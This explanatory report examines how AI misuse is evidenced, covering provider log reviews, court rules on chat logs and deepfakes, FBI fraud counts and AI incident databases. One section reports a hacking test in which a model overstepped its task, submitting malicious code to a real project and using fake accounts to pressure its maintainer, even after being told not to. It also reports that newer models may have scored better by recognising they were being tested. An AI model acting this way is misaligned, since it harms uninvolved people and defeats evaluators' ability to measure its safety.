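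It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of these that an initial scan had picked out, and the company found nothing else of similar or greater severity. The wider search is much better evidence than the first that there were no other such cases, though it depends partly on how well an AI model reviewed transcripts of other AI models. The episode is also a reason to ask how thoroughly a provider searched when it reports finding no misuse.

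A company could make a later review more convincing by depositing a hash of the relevant logs with a third party on the day it publishes. The hash would not show whether the reviewer had received all the relevant logs.

The main weakness of confidential access is that it usually requires the company's consent, except where the law requires disclosure. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld access, though to a new model rather than to logs. A reviewer who depends on being invited back may also hesitate to publish a harsh conclusion. It would help if the reviewer's contract guaranteed the right to publish and the report stated what the company had refused to show.

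### Two accounts of a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides the fullest example of two organisations documenting the same event from the same logs. In July 2026, AISI found that models had acted against real people and organisations during hacking exercises. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

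This could have looked exactly like a criminal attack to the maintainer, but the transcripts show that it was not misuse. The testers had told the model to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, and the model went beyond that task. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

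The reported rate of unauthorised actions in the incident depends on which test runs are counted. AISI found such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a higher rate, nine of 43, or about 21 per cent. The figures are compatible, because Anthropic counted only the runs with Mythos 5, while AISI's total included other models. If both are correct, the other models account for one run in 79.

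AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on the same day in October. Anthropic examined the main transcript in detail and then the other eight. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe. AISI concentrated on the worst case and ran experiments to find out why it happened. During the original test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so one possible explanation was that it had honestly mistaken them for part of the exercise.

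Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report behind AISI's account. They went back to the moment before the model submitted the code and edited the summary of earlier work that it was using as its memory. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either asked the model about the situation or let it continue with a simulator in place of the internet.

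After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even after all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. These results are strong evidence that an honest mistake was not the whole explanation. An outside investigator could not have obtained them from the original log alone, because it records only one run, not what the model would have done with different information.

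Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have affected its answers to direct questions more than its behaviour on long tasks, but note that testing this would require detailed information about the training, which Anthropic has. They also report that they left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of these experiments because it too often recognised that it was in a simulation, and this disclosure makes the other results easier to trust.

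The two accounts are less independent than separate investigations would be, because both rely on AISI's transcripts and the teams discussed their findings. A gap in the records would therefore affect both. Their agreement still has some value because AISI and Anthropic had different interests. AISI had left the internet connection on, so it had a reason to stress the model's conduct, while Anthropic had a reason to stress the test conditions. Each accepted some responsibility. AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave, and eWeek reports that Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and its model's behaviour.

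They also had to protect the people Mythos 5 had targeted. A few researchers at each organisation worked with the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for a separate review. Companies could use the same two levels of access for misuse cases, so that only the small group sees victims' names or stolen files.

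XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested. AISI's researchers write only that such awareness may partly explain the improvement, so the two explanations could both be true. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30 per cent with Mythos 5.1. If the newer model was better at recognising a simulation, the fall overstates how much safer it would be in real use. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour.

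## What police and court records can prove about AI use in crime

An AI company chooses which misuse to disclose, but police can seize a suspect's phone, a judge can order the company to hand over its records, and the opposing side can challenge what those records show at trial. However, many official statements about AI in crime come early in an investigation, when a police spokesman describes what officers believe before anyone has tested it.

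### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. The employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues, and over a week made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about £20 million), according to the South China Morning Post. Construction Management's *Arup victim of multimillion deepfake scam* reports that he discovered the fraud only after speaking to head office.

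Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent, told reporters that everyone on the video call except the employee was an impersonation. According to Chan in Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), the fraudsters found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. He said they recorded the videos beforehand and the fake colleagues did not interact with the victim. Arup later confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*.

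The impersonation is easy to prove, because police or Arup only had to ask the real people whether they had been on the call. The basis for the claim that AI was used is much less clear. Neither the police nor Arup appears to have published a recording, a forensic analysis or the name of a program, and Arup declined to give details because the investigation was still going on. When Chan spoke, police had made no arrests, so they had no suspect's computer to search. Chan may have had a recording or relied on the employee, who said the colleagues on the call talked but never answered him.

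If the videos were pre-recorded, the fraudsters could have played genuine old footage with an impersonator's voice over it. Accounts also differ on where the material came from. One says YouTube, while Construction Management reports that police said the fakes came from past video conferences. These could both be right if the conferences were on YouTube. If they were internal meetings, someone must have obtained the recordings from the company or a participant, although Arup said that nobody had compromised its internal systems.

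AI is still the most likely explanation, but Arup's confirmation adds little to the police account. The firm may have been repeating what detectives told it, and it had a reason to prefer that explanation, because losing £20 million to a deepfake is less embarrassing than losing it to an ordinary phishing message.

### The Las Vegas queries

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Six days later, police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack (Fortune, 2025). They released slides of questions about explosives, guns and fireworks he had typed several days before the explosion, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI.

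The slides are good evidence that he asked the questions and, together with the notes he left, of what he intended. They don't show that the answers helped him, and as a Green Beret he may already have known much of what ChatGPT told him. To show that the answers helped, investigators would have to compare them with what he did next. The link would be fairly convincing if he changed his plan straight after an answer or repeated a mistake that ChatGPT had made.

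OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the model's role, but it also admitted that the model had answered at least some of his questions. Although he could have found the information elsewhere, the chatbot might have saved him hours of searching. An outsider would need the full conversation to judge how much it helped.

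The police statement that Livelsberger used ChatGPT "to help plan" the attack accurately describes his purpose. The published evidence doesn't establish that ChatGPT actually helped him, though many readers will take the statement to mean that it did. Because he died, he won't face a criminal trial where lawyers could argue the point.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. According to a letter to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). They did not refer it to the police because they "did not identify credible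 and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

OpenAI's statements describe its threshold for calling the police in different ways. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes the company as requiring a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". Under that wording, a credible plan for an attack a year away would be enough, but it would not be if the plan had to be both credible and imminent. The stricter version is probably right, because O'Leary used it when writing formally to a minister who was likely to check.

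*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm with an interest in the case, relays a Wall Street Journal report that roughly a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Edelson also writes that OpenAI "potentially knew about the shooting before it happened". The known facts don't support this. They show that the company saw signs of possible violence in June, but not that it knew of a plan for the February shooting.

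The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Officers were then reviewing electronic devices and online activity. After police named the shooter, OpenAI found that she had used a second account and told police about that too. The company's ban had not kept her off ChatGPT, and its systems for catching returning users had missed her.

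O'Leary writes in her letter that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and that OpenAI can now refer someone to the police even if the conversation doesn't mention a target, a method and a time. The company also promised direct contacts for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. She writes that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria.

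O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the attack. She doesn't mention whether anyone reviewed the accounts the company had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have brought this account to police attention in time.

None of these statements reveals what Van Rootselaar wrote or what ChatGPT answered. OpenAI said it had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities", according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. That phrase names a category the company monitors, not a finding that ChatGPT contributed to the shooting eight months later.

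### How chat logs reach a court

Investigators can get a suspect's conversations from a device or from the provider. A phone or laptop may hold screenshots, screen recordings or an account that is still logged in, and finding the device in the suspect's possession helps to prove who used it. The provider's copy may include login records and conversations the suspect deleted. American investigators can ask a judge for a search warrant to get this copy. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in Maine, as the first known case of a federal warrant for OpenAI user data. A provider may also volunteer the records, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge.

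Suspects have tried to keep their chatbot conversations out of court. A federal judge in New York rejected a fraud defendant's argument that legal privilege protected his exchanges with a chatbot in *United States v. Heppner* in February 2026, according to Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* (2026). Legal experts told CNN that the law treats chat logs much like Google searches, which prosecutors have long used as evidence of motive and state of mind.

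Before a jury sees a log, the party offering it must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. The federal standard, in Rule 901(a), is low. The judge asks only whether there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the log authentic. A detective who copied the conversation from a phone can testify to having done so, or the provider can certify its records under Rule 902(13) instead of sending a witness.

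A certified log is good proof that an account exchanged certain messages at certain times. It doesn't prove who was typing, which prosecutors may have to establish from a phone's location or from personal details in the messages. Screenshots are weaker evidence because anyone can fake them, but a defendant who challenges one needs more than that general point. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which the trial judge refused to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message. An appeals court upheld the ruling because the defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

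Another problem is that prosecutors select which messages to show the court. AI Directory reports that prosecutors of the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University said they might use more than 200 of his roughly 13,000 ChatGPT messages, less than 2 per cent, at a trial then set for October 2026. Angry or violent messages look different alone than among thousands about homework, so a court needs to give the defence the full log.

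### Allegations and verdicts

An affidavit is a sworn statement, often by an investigator who wants a warrant. An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury. Both require only "probable cause", roughly "reasonable grounds to believe", and the accused usually has no chance to answer. They are therefore allegations, even when they describe the use of AI in detail. A verdict is a finding, because a jury reaches it after both sides have challenged the evidence, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

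*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an American case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings, and a person in Texas was indicted for something that had never happened. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the public docket. The fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa points out that nobody has established whether AI made the recordings, so it would be wrong to classify this as a deepfake case.

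Even a verdict may prove nothing about AI use. Federal prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting a fire on New Year's Day 2025 that grew into the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, which killed 12 people. *Prosecutors used ChatGPT logs as evidence in the Palisades fire trial* reports that at his first trial, they used phone location data, security camera footage and witnesses along with his ChatGPT logs. He had asked the chatbot to generate images of fire and had asked why he was always so angry. TechSpot's *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (2026) reports that he had also asked whether he could be held responsible for a fire that his fallen cigarette had caused.

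Prosecutors used the logs as evidence of his state of mind. They didn't allege that ChatGPT had helped him light the fire, so this tested evidence about AI use but wasn't a case of AI misuse. The messages were also ambiguous. He could have asked about the cigarette to prepare an excuse, or because he was worried. His lawyer stressed that he had called the authorities about the fire.

The first jury to try Jonathan Rinderknecht over the Palisades Fire deadlocked in June 2026, with ten of the twelve jurors in favour of acquittal (Ding and Weber, 2026, *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty*). A second jury convicted him of arson in November (Scripps News, 2026, *Man accused of sparking deadly Palisades Fire found guilty of arson*). Jurors cited his testimony as key evidence (Eastman, 2026, *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*). The conviction establishes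 that he committed arson, but not what he meant by any of his messages to ChatGPT, because a jury doesn't have to explain how it interpreted each piece of evidence.

### Proposed Rule 707

The American committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence has been considering AI for three years. Its proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone accepts is AI output, such as a face-recognition match. An expert who relies on such a system must already satisfy Rule 702, which requires enough data and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, explains that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if a party offers the output without an expert. An employee who merely "pressed the button" could present the match without knowing how the software works.

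Rule 707 would apply the same tests to the output itself. After public comments, the committee revised its draft so that a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies, only in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to notify its opponent in advance.

The rule would matter in AI misuse cases because deepfake detectors are themselves AI systems. Suppose a police officer uploads a clip to a detector and tells the jury that it scored 94 per cent fake. Under the draft, the judge would consider whether anyone had validated the tool in similar conditions and whether independent evaluators had tested it. Many detectors would have difficulty meeting those criteria because they perform much worse on circulating material than on academic datasets.

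The American College of Trial Lawyers supports proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 because AI output often functions like expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association calls the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis. That objection seems weak when no expert testifies, which is the situation the committee wants the rule to address.

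WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) makes a more interesting criticism, that the rule's original text would backfire by letting in more unreliable evidence, presumably because it appeared to approve AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth is right about the status quo, and the revised draft's preference for an expert should address much of WLF's concern.

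The two sides also disagree about whether the problem exists yet. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness told the committee that he had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both could be correct, because the witness's claim covered only generative AI, which excludes tools such as face recognition, and because judges admit much evidence without writing an opinion that a search could find.

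The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 it decided not to publish the revised version yet. Bloomberg Law calculated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that the rule, in any form, was more than three years from taking effect.

### Draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes

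The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), for recordings and other items that one party offers as genuine and the other calls AI fabrications. The challenger would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated at least part of the item. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the usual one.

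Suppose a mother testifies that she recognises her son's voice on a recording. Her testimony is normally enough for the jury to hear the recording. Under the draft, if the defence produced actual evidence that the recording was a deepfake, her word would usually not be enough, since a good voice clone might fool her too. The prosecution might need the original file, phone records or someone who was present at the conversation.

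The draft is a sensible response to the liar's dividend because it makes lawyers support a claim of fakery before the other side has to spend money refuting it. But a poor defendant who knows that a recording is fake may need an expert to produce that initial evidence, and the draft doesn't provide one.

The committee has kept the draft in reserve because courts have reported few cases. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, and that OpenAI and Meta warn the problem could grow. The survey is good evidence that few lawyers raise the issue but poor evidence that few fakes reach court, since nobody challenges a fake that fools everyone. The committee learned of the fabricated recordings in the Texas case from one judge's survey response.

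Rule 901(c) also wouldn't help much to prove AI misuse. In a trial over a fraud like the one against Arup, prosecutors would offer a recording of the call as a fake. To authenticate it, they would have to show that it was the video the fraudsters had used. They would then need other evidence, perhaps from an expert or a suspect's computer, that AI had made it.

LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether either rule was needed. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario was moving ahead with its own civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected a text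 that month.

### Official counts of AI-enabled fraud

Few frauds reach a judge, so estimates of how often criminals use AI rely on complaints. The best-known official count comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report on 2025. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives the totals for comparison.

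| | Complaints that mention AI | All complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 22,364 | 1,008,597 |
| Reported losses | $893 million | $20.877 billion |
| Average loss | About $39,900 | About $20,700 |

Complaints that mention AI make up about 2 per cent of the total but about 4 per cent of the losses. This difference may come mostly from the type of fraud, so it does not show that AI makes fraud twice as profitable. Investment scams, which tend to cause large losses with or without AI, account for $632 million of the $893 million lost in complaints that mention AI.

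The victim usually decides whether AI was involved. IC3 says its annual reports are based on the information it receives, and it receives nearly 3,000 complaints a day. At that volume, investigators could examine recordings for only a small share of complaints, even where recordings exist. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme would also probably mention AI in a complaint, even if the swindlers used none. Unless IC3 removes such complaints, they inflate the count.

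SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That may be right, but many of the individual complaints could still be wrong about AI. Suppose a third of the 22,364 complainants were wrong to think AI was involved, and 3 per cent of the other 986,233 complaints involved AI that nobody noticed. The true number of complaints involving AI would be about 44,500, about twice the official count.

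The loss figure may also overstate AI's role, because if a complaint mentions AI, the whole loss apparently goes into the AI total, whatever part AI played. If Arup had filed such a complaint, all HK$200 million would have counted, although the fraud began with an ordinary message. Victims who have read about voice cloning are also more likely to suspect it, so a rise in next year's figure could reflect more AI fraud, more awareness of it, or both.

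IC3 could check a random sample of 400 of the 22,364 complaints. Investigators could contact the victims, listen to any recordings and sort the cases by the basis for the claim that AI was used, such as a forensic test, a suspect's device or the victim's impression. Each category's share would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. IC3 could then estimate how many of the complaints rest on more than suspicion, though not how much AI fraud goes unnoticed.

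## How AI incident databases source and word their records

An allegation of AI misuse that reaches the press may enter a public incident database. Researchers, journalists and officials can then cite the entry without reading the articles behind it. The two best-known databases compile their records differently. Members of the public submit sources to the AI Incident Database, and human editors write the records. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses language models to sort news stories for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

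### What the AI Incident Database accepts

The AI Incident Database's current rules date from 1 October 2026. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" and does not independently decide whether each claim is true.

Editors keep reports and incident records separate. A report is a source, such as a news article or a court filing, and editors preserve its wording. An incident record is the editors' summary of an event, usually about 500 characters long, with the reports attached. If a victim later sues, an article about the lawsuit becomes another report on the same incident. Separating the two keeps heavily covered events from being counted many times and lets readers check the summary against its sources.

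An incident record needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. One source can be enough if it supports the essential facts, whereas UN investigators aim for two additional independent sources for each piece of information. Near harm means something outside the system prevented the damage. A voice-cloning scam counts if a bank clerk stops the transfer, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. Editors normally exclude forecasts, laboratory demonstrations, service outages and chatbot errors that nobody relied on.

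To judge the AI's role, editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI. The AI need not be the only cause or even the main one. The quoted words make the test much easier to pass than a test of causal contribution. In the Kolkata case, an impostor might have got the money without a cloned voice, but in a different way. If that difference is enough, the test establishes little more than that AI was involved, and editors usually have to rely on the source even for that.

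The database also covers accidents and security failures, and Atherton and McGregor treat misuse as one way of analysing a record, not as a separate type. The total number of incidents is therefore not a count of AI misuse.

### Choosing sources and words

Editors build each record on a "baseline report", the best public source for the event. They prefer primary documents, such as a regulator's notice or a court filing, followed by independent reporting with clear sourcing, local or specialist sources with unique facts, and first-hand social media posts when no other direct evidence exists. When sources are equally good, they use the earliest one without a paywall. Free access helps readers check the record, but the earliest reports are often the least tested.

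Atherton and McGregor warn that an institution can be a good source on what it did and still protect itself when describing who was responsible. This is a fair description of AI companies' reports on misuse. However, the source ranking only guides editors, and the record has no field for a source's grade. A record based on a verdict therefore has the same layout as one based on a single social media post, so editors have to show the difference in the wording.

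| What the sources establish | How editors should word it |
|---|---|
| An allegation or a pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| A company admits the event but not wider wrongdoing | State the event directly; stay cautious about disputed causes or harm |
| A court or regulator finds a violation | State the finding and, where useful, who made it |
| A settlement without an admission | Keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged |
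| A dispute over whether AI made something | Attribute the conclusion, as in "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated" |

These rules prevent editors from presenting an accusation as fact, but readers can't tell from "reportedly" how strong the evidence is. The word could describe a claim by six officers with first-hand knowledge or by one unnamed person repeating a rumour.

The word "Reportedly" can also end up in the wrong place. The guide's model title for misuse puts "AI-Generated" and the medium first, then "Reportedly" before the harm. For the Kolkata case, that would give "AI-Generated Voice Reportedly Defrauded Man in Kolkata, India", which hedges the fraud but presents the use of AI as fact. "Man in Kolkata, India, Defrauded by Reportedly AI-Generated Voice" would match the evidence much better. Editors can also add a note attributing the claim of AI involvement to its source,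 but notes are optional.

### Contested claims and corrections

The guide is stricter about identifying systems and actors. Editors must not infer from a tool's popularity or the style of its output that OpenAI or Google developed it. Terms such as "state-linked" must match how the source describes its evidence, because an account's origin, language and themes do not prove state control. This rule prevents editors from strengthening a source's attribution, but the record can still repeat an attribution that the source itself overstated.

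For synthetic media, a detector's result alone may not be enough for an editor to state that AI made something. This rule is sensible because detectors often flag real recordings. Editors should use the label "voice cloning" only if a source explicitly establishes that someone imitated a particular voice. They also have to check whether the source describes the material as AI-generated, suspected of being AI-generated, or digitally altered.

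If later reporting undermines a central claim, editors should pause work on the record or revise it. If nothing supports AI involvement any longer, they may reclassify or remove the record. This is a better rule than most sanctions panels follow, but it depends on someone noticing the later report. Removal can also leave people who have cited the record with no explanation, so a visible retraction would be more useful.

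Neither of the guide's two pre-publication checklists includes a step for editors to contact the person or company they are about to name. Editors may reasonably rely on a newspaper that has already done so. But if the only source is a social media post, the accused may never have had a chance to reply.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's monitor covers far more news and relies much less on human judgement. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that began in November 2024. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day have an AI-related tag.

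A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one then sorts the rest into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. Next, the models classify each article, and the system keeps the most common label. The system then selects three articles based on how highly their outlets rank in their own countries, and another model uses them to write the title, summary and other details. Finally, a model compares the new entry with the ten most similar ones and determines whether to merge them.

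The OECD states that it does not verify the news it collects, and a majority vote among articles does not verify it either. If two of three articles describe an event as a hazard, the OECD records it as a hazard, even if only the third reporter spoke to a witness. The articles may not be independent of one another, and an outlet's popularity shows little about how close its reporters were to the event.

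The monitor collects articles for four days, and a model writes the summary when the entry is first added. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Forensic examination of a video or a drone often takes longer than four days, so a correction may appear as a second entry while the original summary stays unchanged. This may be one reason the monitor's entries on the Zaporizhzhia strike and on Microsoft's work for the Israeli military went beyond the evidence.

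### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD also wants people to submit incidents directly. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country and the system's name are optional.

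| Field | Mandatory | What it reveals about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting material | Yes | Links or files that others can examine |
| Submitter's relation to the incident | Yes | Possible access and bias |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Yes | The submitter's view of the cause, but not the reasons for it |
| System's name and version | No | What investigators would need to test |
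| Steps to reproduce the incident | No | Whether others can repeat the result |

The submission form has no field for how confident the submitter is. Its question about the submitter's relation to the incident usefully separates regulators, developers, users and people affected. But one option covers anyone else with "partial or substantial knowledge", whether from first-hand experience or research, so an eyewitness and someone who read about the event could tick the same box.

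The field on the AI's role is poorly suited to recording misuse because it puts "overreliance and intentional misuse" in a single category. That category would include both a doctor who trusts a bad recommendation and an official who uses face recognition to spy on people. A separate optional field for "unintended/wrongful" use could help distinguish them. There is also no option for suspected AI involvement, so an unsure submitter has to choose a cause or explain the doubt under "other".

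These gaps may come from how Perset and colleagues built the form. They collected 88 possible fields from four existing systems, kept ten that appeared in at least three of them, and added 19 others. One of the four systems was a portal for product recall notices issued by government authorities. A confidence field is less necessary in these notices because an authority has already decided that there is a problem.

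### Biases in the records

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two databases. McGregor co-wrote both the paper and the editorial guide, so the paper's criticisms of the AI Incident Database come partly from an insider. At the time, that database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

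One analysis describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's role, make a record and report it, and the database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Differences in pass rates compound across the filters. If 80 per cent of one kind of case passes each filter, about 26 per cent reaches the database, compared with less than 2 per cent for a kind with a 50 per cent pass rate at each filter.

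Incidents are most likely to be recorded if they are dramatic, obviously involve AI, are reported in English, and have victims with the money and confidence to complain. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with the case of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where people don't speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Atherton and McGregor also expect wealthy countries and prominent companies to be overrepresented, and advise editors to check local outlets and use non-English search terms where they can.

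Submitters are another source of bias. Of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received, 4,932 came from 123 named people, an average of about 40 each. Most of them submitted articles they happened to read, though some ran keyword searches. If a few of these people became interested in deepfakes, the number of deepfake records could rise without deepfakes becoming more common.

Classification adds further errors. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* describes a language-model tool that sorts the records for analysis but misclassifies some. The tool stores a short justification for each decision, which helps people find the mistakes. The OECD gives two figures for its monitor's output, around 10 incidents or hazards a day and an average of 30, without explaining the difference.

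Media attention also affects the totals. TIME reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the 2024 total. It attributes part of the rise to increased coverage. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a 2026 conference talk on the OECD's data, found that incidents had increased but remained a stable share of AI-related events. This could happen if the OECD's data largely tracked the growth of AI news, or if harm and news grew together.

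The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares each theme's share of coverage instead of totals. This largely removes the effect of general growth in AI news, but a theme's share can still fall because journalists lose interest in it.

### Counting chatbot conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tested their method by asking in how many conversations a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when Americans sought support. The harm they counted was the conversation itself, not a death or an injury. Most such conversations don't involve AI misuse, but the test clearly shows what can go wrong when people count incident records.

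| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harm count a language model assigned to those records | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and composites | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |

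The number of records in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, while the harm count rose at least five-thousandfold. Six of the 12 records for 2025 concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composites, which cover a general pattern instead of a single event. Two of the composites account for almost all of the increase in the harm count. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms.

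The OpenAI statement fits the question especially poorly because it describes how many people may be at risk, not how many received a harmful answer. It would therefore be wrong to cite 110,025 as the number of people harmed by chatbots. The number of OECD entries is also misleading. It rose almost tenfold, but removing duplicates and composites left three individual cases in 2025, compared with one the year before.

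To estimate the number of conversations, the researchers mainly used OpenAI's figures. The company had reported that around 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had also reported how often its models responded badly to such conversations. The researchers applied these rates to all chatbots. They estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but that the harmful share fell from 60 to about 33 per cent because many more people were using chatbots. Incident records alone could not have shown both changes.

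These estimates are uncertain. OpenAI judged its own models using "challenging" conversations, where bad answers are probably more common than in ordinary ones. Other companies' chatbots may behave differently. The researchers' simulation gave a probability of only about 59 per cent that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

AI incident databases contain allegations, some of which may be false or may not involve AI, so calling the databases a "hard lower bound" on the true amount of harm is too strong. It is still reasonable to think that the true total for most kinds of harm is higher than the number of recorded cases, because so many cases never reach a database.

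Misuse is even harder to measure. People who attack others with AI don't announce it, and victims may never notice a failed attempt. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by using a rough measure of how many people were exposed, because they did not know how many had been targeted.

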